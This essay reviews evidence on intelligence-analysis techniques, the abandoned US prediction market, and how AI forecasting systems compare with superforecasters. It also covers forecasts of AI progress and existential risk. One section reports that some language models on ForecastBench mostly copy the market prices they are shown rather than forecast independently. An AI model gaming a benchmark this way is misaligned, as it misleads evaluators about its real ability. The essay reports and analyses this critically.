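The standard closest to ACH, which covers whether a report analyzes alternatives, had no detectable link with the Brier score. Neither did the standards for describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, and showing relevance to the reader. The finding about alternatives is surprising if analysts go wrong mainly because they overlook them. But many reports handled alternatives badly, which left few good examples to compare, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems.

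The correlation also doesn't show that rigor causes accuracy. A talented trainee may both write a better report and forecast better. The raters scored the reports after the forecast dates had passed, so they may have remembered how some events turned out and judged those reports accordingly. And they gave the 2023 reports higher rigor scores than those from other years, but the 2023 forecasts were no more accurate.

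### The case for the techniques

Besides accuracy, defenders of structured techniques argue that a written table makes an analyst's reasoning transparent, so that a manager or successor can see where it went wrong. The British analysts' written work gives this argument limited support. Of the 25 ACH users, 15 checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with 1 of the 25 other analysts, though the ACH users' instructions had told them to check. But only 16 of the ACH users reached a final conclusion that matched their own table, so for the remaining nine the table was a poor record of how they reached their answer. Among the analysts who didn't use ACH, the researchers could trace the reasoning of 16, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched it.

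Heuer also expected ACH to help teams by giving them a shared way to discuss disagreements without making them personal. None of the experiments with working analysts tested this, because everyone worked alone. An earlier study observed nine student groups, but all of them used a shared version of ACH, so there were no groups without it for comparison. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was weaker where members began with different views. This suggests that an agency might gain more from choosing people who disagree than from giving them ACH.

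The most important claim made for the techniques is that they guard against early closure, or settling on an answer before considering the others. The evidence from direct tests is thin and mixed. A 2008 experiment with 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without analytic experience but not in analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. A 2019 study found no reduction. The exercise with the captured man couldn't test the claim, because the analysts received all four hypotheses and every relevant clue. In real work, a technique might be most valuable when it makes someone think of an explanation that nobody had written down, such as the possibility that Iraq was hiding its lack of weapons.

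ACH could still help with messy problems, although Mandel and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on an easy, tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Twelve clues on one page are easy to keep track of. The 2009 manual recommends ACH for large amounts of data, where a table could help by stopping analysts from forgetting things. That possibility is a reason to run another test, but agencies have taught the technique for years without one. The test need not take much time or effort. The British experiment took a morning or an afternoon of a scheduled training day, and the agency only had to teach half of the class a little later.

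## Why American agencies dropped the market, and what came after

American agencies kept teaching ACH with no evidence that it improved accuracy, yet they let their classified prediction market, the ICPM, close although it had forecast better than their written reports. The market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One person who knew it well estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime.

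*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the agencies dropped the market. IARPA had helped to launch it and needed another office to run it and get its forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's polls were used even less. The agencies shared the project's training course with analysts, but nobody the researchers spoke to knew of any attempt to put a poll's forecast into a finished report.

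### What people who knew the market blamed

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had written or read intelligence in their jobs, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. The researchers grouped the answers by five possible obstacles, and an answer could fall under more than one.

| Obstacle | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% |
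| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the platforms' accuracy | 12 | 48% |
| Platforms hard to use | 2 | 8% |
| Methods hard to understand | 2 | 8% |

Some of the explanations involved bureaucratic politics. Several people said that no office had the job of spreading new tools across all the agencies. One said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Others thought the market threatened careers, because it counted a junior analyst's opinion as much as a senior one's and would leave a record of mistakes. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports a similar suggestion from Tetlock, that American agencies stopped holding tournaments because these exposed how inaccurate seasoned professionals were. The interviews lend this some support, but the people who mentioned such fears were mostly guessing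 at how others felt.

The complaint about usefulness deserves more weight. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Neither the market nor the polls summarized that reasoning, so a minister given only "35 percent" would have nothing to question. Another interviewee said that big decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. That seems too strong, since an ambassador deciding whether to evacuate staff might care a great deal about the difference.

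One analyst admitted having had no idea that the market was valuable, and had assumed the traders were bored people without real jobs. The first published comparison of the market's accuracy with that of written reports came out only in 2018, two years before the market's funding ran out. Even an analyst who had read it might reasonably have been unimpressed, because the individual readers in that study forecast about as well as the market did. Samotin and colleagues find it puzzling that agencies ignored an accurate tool, but it is less puzzling if good analysts learned little from it.

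The sample is obviously biased, because Samotin and colleagues found interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and referrals from other interviewees. They accept that these people probably liked crowd forecasting more than most officials do, though they say it isn't clear how this would affect their explanations. But people who like a tool seem likely to blame its failure on bureaucracy or ignorance rather than on the tool. The officials who gave the market back to IARPA would be the most useful witnesses, but the interviews were anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether any of them took part.

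The main question also asked interviewees how they would get new forecasting projects past the research stage, rather than what was holding such projects back, so the researchers had to infer which obstacle each person had in mind. They counted only three more people for the first obstacle in the table than for the third, so the order of the top three means little. The gap between the top three and the last two is much more reliable.

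Most interviewees who complained of a lack of interest wanted a senior official to sponsor the platform. The Defense Intelligence Agency's experience in the 1970s suggests that a sponsor is not enough, since its use of percentages faded after the officials who had pushed for them left. A rule might last longer, and sixty percent of interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. Experience with structured techniques gives some support to both views, since agencies still teach them because of a legal mandate, but analysts often don't apply them as taught.

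One interviewee raised a more mundane problem. Finished reports have to document their sources in a set format, and the market's prices were awkward to cite. An agency could have fixed that easily.

### Successors

While the market was still running, IARPA began to study whether people and statistical models forecast better together than people do alone. SAGE, a project led by the University of Southern California, entered IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. According to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), SAGE competed with two other systems throughout 2019 on more than 400 questions, such as how much oil Venezuela would produce that October.

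SAGE showed its volunteers a model's forecast, which they could use as a starting point. It then combined human and machine forecasts, gave more weight to recent forecasts and skilled people, and corrected for overconfidence. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, report that 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months, and that the hybrid was more accurate than a human-only system. A longer version of the paper, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), gives the hybrid's best Brier score as about 0.31 and its lead over the best human-only method as 0.033, an improvement of about a tenth. (These are probably on IARPA's original scale, from 0 to 2, which doesn't affect the proportion.)

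The models may have contributed little to the gain. When the researchers applied SAGE's formula for combining people's forecasts to the human-only group, they got 31 percent of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own volunteers brought that to 97 percent. Mixing in the models' forecasts directly added almost nothing, even though the formula treated each one as worth four to eight average people. The models could still have helped earlier, because SAGE's volunteers had seen their forecasts, but Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* that forecasters often mistrust models and underuse them. The best hybrid method also drew on both groups of volunteers, so it had more people than the method it beat. As in IARPA's first tournament, the clearest gains came from a better formula and a bigger pool of people.

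Another IARPA program, FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings), dealt with judgments about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Analysts often make such judgments, for example when they ask whether West Germany would have built a nuclear bomb without access to American weapons. Nobody can score these judgments, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. FOCUS therefore used simulated worlds that researchers can rerun this way, including the strategy game Civilization V.

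The British government opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Civil servants, intelligence officers, diplomats and academics forecast on it anonymously and can vote for each other's comments. Arc Digital reports that in its first few years 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 forecast regularly, answering 30 to 40 open questions at a time. Unlike the ICPM, Cosmic Bazaar uses only public information. Of the 18 American interviewees with an opinion on this, half preferred an unclassified platform and a third wanted both a classified and an unclassified one.

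Its users had made about 8 forecasts each, compared with 44 on the much older American market, so low participation is probably a problem here too. The government doesn't publish the results, and outsiders can't tell whether its forecasts are accurate or whether anyone acts on them.

The nearest American successor to the market is INFER, a public platform outside the agencies where volunteers forecast questions of interest to policymakers. It is now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, after the research institute that runs it. INFER's staff wrote in *Looking back* (2023) that US government users had used its crowd forecasts in intelligence analysis and policy decisions. The platform was still supplying questions for other researchers' tests in July 2026. This arrangement avoids having to find an owner inside the government, but it doesn't give analysts a reason to cite the forecasts.

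### Language models catch up

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest rivals to human forecasters. Testing them on past events is risky because the answers may have appeared in their training data or in a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that slightly beat superforecasters, scoring 0.108 against 0.111 (lower is better), on two sets of questions that had already resolved. Its developers found that 1.65 percent of its search results leaked later information, so a lead of 0.003 is too small to trust.

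ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking only about the future. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices and interest rates. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

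Cassi's system, which ranked first, uses some of the same ideas as IARPA's tournament. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model assess their reasoning before it gives a final forecast.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and later comparisons rely on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, the company adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is a fair complaint because the tournament research linked both teamwork and updating to better scores, so the AI systems had matched superforecasters working in poor conditions.

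The company's other objection was that some models copy market prices. On platform questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system was only as accurate as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers.

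Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* what copying would score. These were the scores on platform questions in August 2026, on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect foresight.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own runs of language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
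| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 would have done at least as well by copying the price they saw. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. That test is a little harsh, because it actually uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later.

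Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the market if each is tested separately. Dominus thinks separate tests are reasonable because other people had already singled them out. But the institute singled out Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, so some of Cassi's lead may be luck.

So copying the market price can't explain the top scores, though starting from the price and adjusting it might. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both they and the top systems may be good at improving on a crowd's forecast. That skill is useful, but intelligence agencies often have questions for which there is no crowd forecast. The plain models did hardly better than 50 percent when they didn't see a price. They also lacked the search tools and other aids that specialized systems use, so their score is a poor guide to how Cassi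 would do without a market price.

### People against machines on fresh questions

Metaculus runs a test that meets several of Good Judgment's objections. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer new questions each season. They can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the competing AI systems ("bots"). Metaculus combines the ten best bots, chosen by their performance on other questions, into a team.

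The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b / h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the humans gave to it. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
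| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave 70 percent to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57 percent. At −0.26, the bots would give 69.8 percent. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although the comparison could miss a modest human lead. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the margin of error ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

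The best individuals were still human. Professionals took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's open tournament, and a bot came third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August 20 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

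A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Many bots run on the same few language models, so they probably share many mistakes. Choosing the best performers matters for bots, as it did for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

### What an agency could do with them

AI forecasting systems are cheap. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked one how likely colds were to become half as common by 2040, and got an answer of 7 percent in five minutes for $8. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. An agency that ran such a system on its own network wouldn't need hundreds of analysts to find time to trade, so the low participation that hurt the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) would matter less.

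But only 2 of the 25 American interviewees blamed the difficulty of using the platforms. A machine forecast would still need an office responsible for it, a senior reader who wants it, and reasoning that the reader can follow. The reasoning may be easier to supply, since a language model can write out its reasons, although these may not be what produced the forecast.

The scores also come from questions that public sources can settle, usually within months. Like IARPA's tournament, they provide little evidence of accuracy on questions about what a government is trying to hide. Someone must also write the questions, and when AI systems tried this in Good Judgment's trials, they assumed data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous resolution criteria.

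AI's most important weakness for policymakers may be conditional forecasting, which means judging what will happen if something else does. For example, a minister deciding whether to cut off aid wants to know how the cut would affect a ceasefire. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

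Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose donors cut aid mainly when a ceasefire is already failing. An accurate forecaster will then predict more collapses after cuts, even if the cuts do no harm. To find the effect of a cut, a forecaster has to compare cases that are otherwise alike. The institute is testing whether AI systems can do this with Freeciv, a free game modeled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them a known answer to score forecasts against.

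## Forecasts of AI progress and AI risk since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also collects people's forecasts about AI. This work began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and dangerous diseases. The tournament had 172 questions about threats to humanity, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100.

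Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved into teams that mixed the two, and finally revised their answers after reading another team's arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. It therefore also offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say, which it could check immediately. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the institute was testing whether these skills are early signs that someone's long-range forecasts are reliable.

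### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had outcomes. Four of the questions were about tests of AI systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
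| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3 percent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If we treat all four as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' scores average about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. But the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four results, so the errors are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

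Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, so they must have done better on other topics, and they were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

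The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on both subjects, which made them more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about language models. Two subjects are too few to show that superforecasters generally expect less change than experts do, but such a tendency would explain how people with excellent records in world politics did so badly on AI.

Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about things that change slowly. So participants seem to have overestimated how much would happen in general, as the traders on the classified market did, but underestimated it in AI. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It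 may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Other forecasters did better on AI. In early 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction above 10 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the survey's organizers, reports the results.

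| Question | Value around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
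| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except on Cybench. Some respondents had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would bring more scrutiny.

The respondents already expected more from AI than almost anyone, yet their biggest miss was underestimating revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure instead of the true one, about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

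The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50 percent. Respondents particularly underestimated how much a model could help a novice with a weapon. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category that April. Questions like these partly test whether forecasters can guess what a company will decide to report.

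People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and if anything were slightly less accurate. A person can expect AI to score high on tests and still think the scores are weak evidence of how soon AI will do everyone's job.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for forecasts every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as having more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers.

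The experts' forecasts barely differed by profession. When the institute compared the professional groups, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This goes against the common belief that economists are skeptical about AI and people in the industry are too optimistic. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts.

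Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, checked in October 2026 how accurate its forecasts had been so far. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
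| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd); most panelists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd); panel average well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

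The FrontierMath row shows a poor forecast by the panel. AI Digest's readers correctly forecast a score of 40 percent for the end of 2025. Months later, most of the panel's eminent specialists expected a score below 32 percent for the end of 2026.

Todd's tally favors his conclusion because he made it when forecasts that were too low could already be proved wrong, but many that were too high could not be judged until their deadlines. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also had a stake in the result, since critics had accused his March 2025 essay on human-level AI of falling for company hype. Still, benchmark scores this far above the forecasts won't come back down, so at least those misses are real.

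Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast progress between the old and new trends. He had also thought of scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Odds make the second point clearer. A rise from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, and so does a rise from 10 to 20. A rise from 10 to 12 increases them by only about a quarter. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. The odds had risen from about 0.026 to 0.7, which is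 nearly five doublings in a little over a year. The first few doublings from a score like 2.5 percent look small in percentage points, which may be why people who track percentage points expect so little progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's first survey with one from April and May 2026. Both surveys asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which narrowed the gap between the groups because the superforecasters had started lower.

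By then the superforecasters in some ways expected faster AI progress than the experts did. The evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. The median superforecaster expected this length to reach eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

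Even the revised forecasts underestimated short-run progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, which implies that it would double roughly every seven months. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Mathematics, and the small print

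Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics more than almost anything else, but some of them will still get excellent scores. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 its expert panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was later, about 2054.

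In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it.

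The panel's 10 percent for 2027 will nevertheless probably count as a good forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research, explains that the question relies on the Clay institute's rules. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A solution from 2026 can't meet those conditions by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed this and forecast 2 percent, which would have a Brier score of 0.0004 if the answer is no. That was skillful reading of the question, but the score wouldn't be evidence that Mayland foresaw how slowly AI would progress in mathematics.

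Mayland gave a 40 percent probability for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The 2030 question is still unresolved. For the answer to be yes, someone would have to publish a solution in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper.

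The two-year rule can't account for all of the panel's low forecasts. It hardly affects the forecast for 2040, when the experts still put the chance of failure at 40 percent. Many of those with low forecasts wrote that AI of the current kind lacked the creativity to solve such problems, or that an Olympiad medal for school-level questions was weak evidence of the ability to solve problems that can take up a whole career. These arguments were reasonable in 2025 but turned out to be wrong within 15 months.

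Public forecasting sites also asked about these problems in incompatible ways. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed proof. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), also on Metaculus, asks only whether AI will solve the next problem to be solved. Its 230 forecasters gave this a 38 percent chance in November 2025. Alpöge worked with Claude, so it isn't obvious that the Riemann proof satisfies a question that requires an AI working alone.

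Wording also caused a mistake in the panel's first report. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and announced that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 percent chance. The critique *A major flaw* objected that panelists had to choose among the three, without a "none of these" option. A commenter then noticed a more serious problem. The survey had asked what share of panelists would pick each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was.

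The survey question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", which is different from the probability that most panelists would choose it. For example, an expert who is sure that the world of 2030 will look moderate to most people, but that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 23 percent, even though this expert sees almost no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". The two numbers match on average only if the panel votes unanimously. The institute corrected its report.

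The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all work that isn't physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Because the 2050 date applies only in that case, the two figures together imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than an even chance.

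### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated, though less often. AI Digest's readers expected three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be. They also slightly overestimated SWE-Bench scores, expecting 88 percent when the result was 80.9. Leaders of AI companies have predicted faster progress than anyone else, and Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic.

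*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate by its writers that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in the scenario. But it underestimated revenue, giving the largest company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year. The scenario described the future its writers thought most likely, but they expected some delay. Their median dates were later because progress has many more ways to be years late than years early.

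Cautious forecasters have been most accurate about jobs and economic growth. Most of the people whose forecasts Todd reviewed expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and he reports that there hasn't been one. The panel expects American white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if past growth continued. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, so his forecast can't be fully judged until 2030. The jump on the Remote Labor Index gives some reason to doubt that employment will stay unaffected for long, but the fact that an AI can do 41 percent of a set of freelance projects doesn't mean it has replaced 41 percent of freelancers.

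Self-driving taxis will be a useful test because on this question the superforecaster, Mayland, is more cautious than the median expert on the panel. These taxis provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2030. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each set of regulations. The two forecasts are close for 2030, so the main difference is how soon the growth comes.

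### Extinction

The tournament's long-run forecasts split the two groups much more than the short-run ones did.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts during four months of argument, with money for anyone who persuaded others.

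Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls, and doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated questions. About 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters also dropped out.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Specialists who dismiss the subject are unlikely to spend four months on it. This could easily have raised the experts' estimates, but it doesn't explain why participants didn't change their forecasts after joining.

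How the institute asked the question may matter even more for such small probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. One of its staff thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of that effect would be much larger than the sixfold gap between the groups.

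The institute had hoped that accuracy on the 38 short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. A score based on 38 questions is noisy, which can hide a real relationship, so a link may yet appear. The experts were less wrong about AI progress and more worried about AI, but someone can correctly predict a gold medal in mathematics and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

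The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence that the risks are low, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a common opinion will seem good at predicting other people's. If most participants gave low estimates, this effect alone could produce the result.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The participants tried to identify which events before 2030 would most change their minds.

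Probability theory limits how much such events can help. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Write r for today's estimate, q for the chance of some event, and r₁ and r₀ for the estimates with and without it:

r = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

Since r₀ can't be negative, q can be at most r / r₁. A skeptic at 0.12 percent who would rise to 20 percent after some event must therefore give that event no more than a 0.6 percent chance. So the skeptics could name events that would convert them, but only ones they thought very unlikely. The worried participants have more room to change their minds, because someone at 20 percent can reasonably expect several years of good news to lower that estimate.

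The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares more recent estimates from the panel and from language models. In this comparison, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Panel's experts, May–June 2026 | Median of four language models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
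| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10 percent, half the median expert's estimate in 2022. The panel is a different and much broader group, including dozens of economists, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

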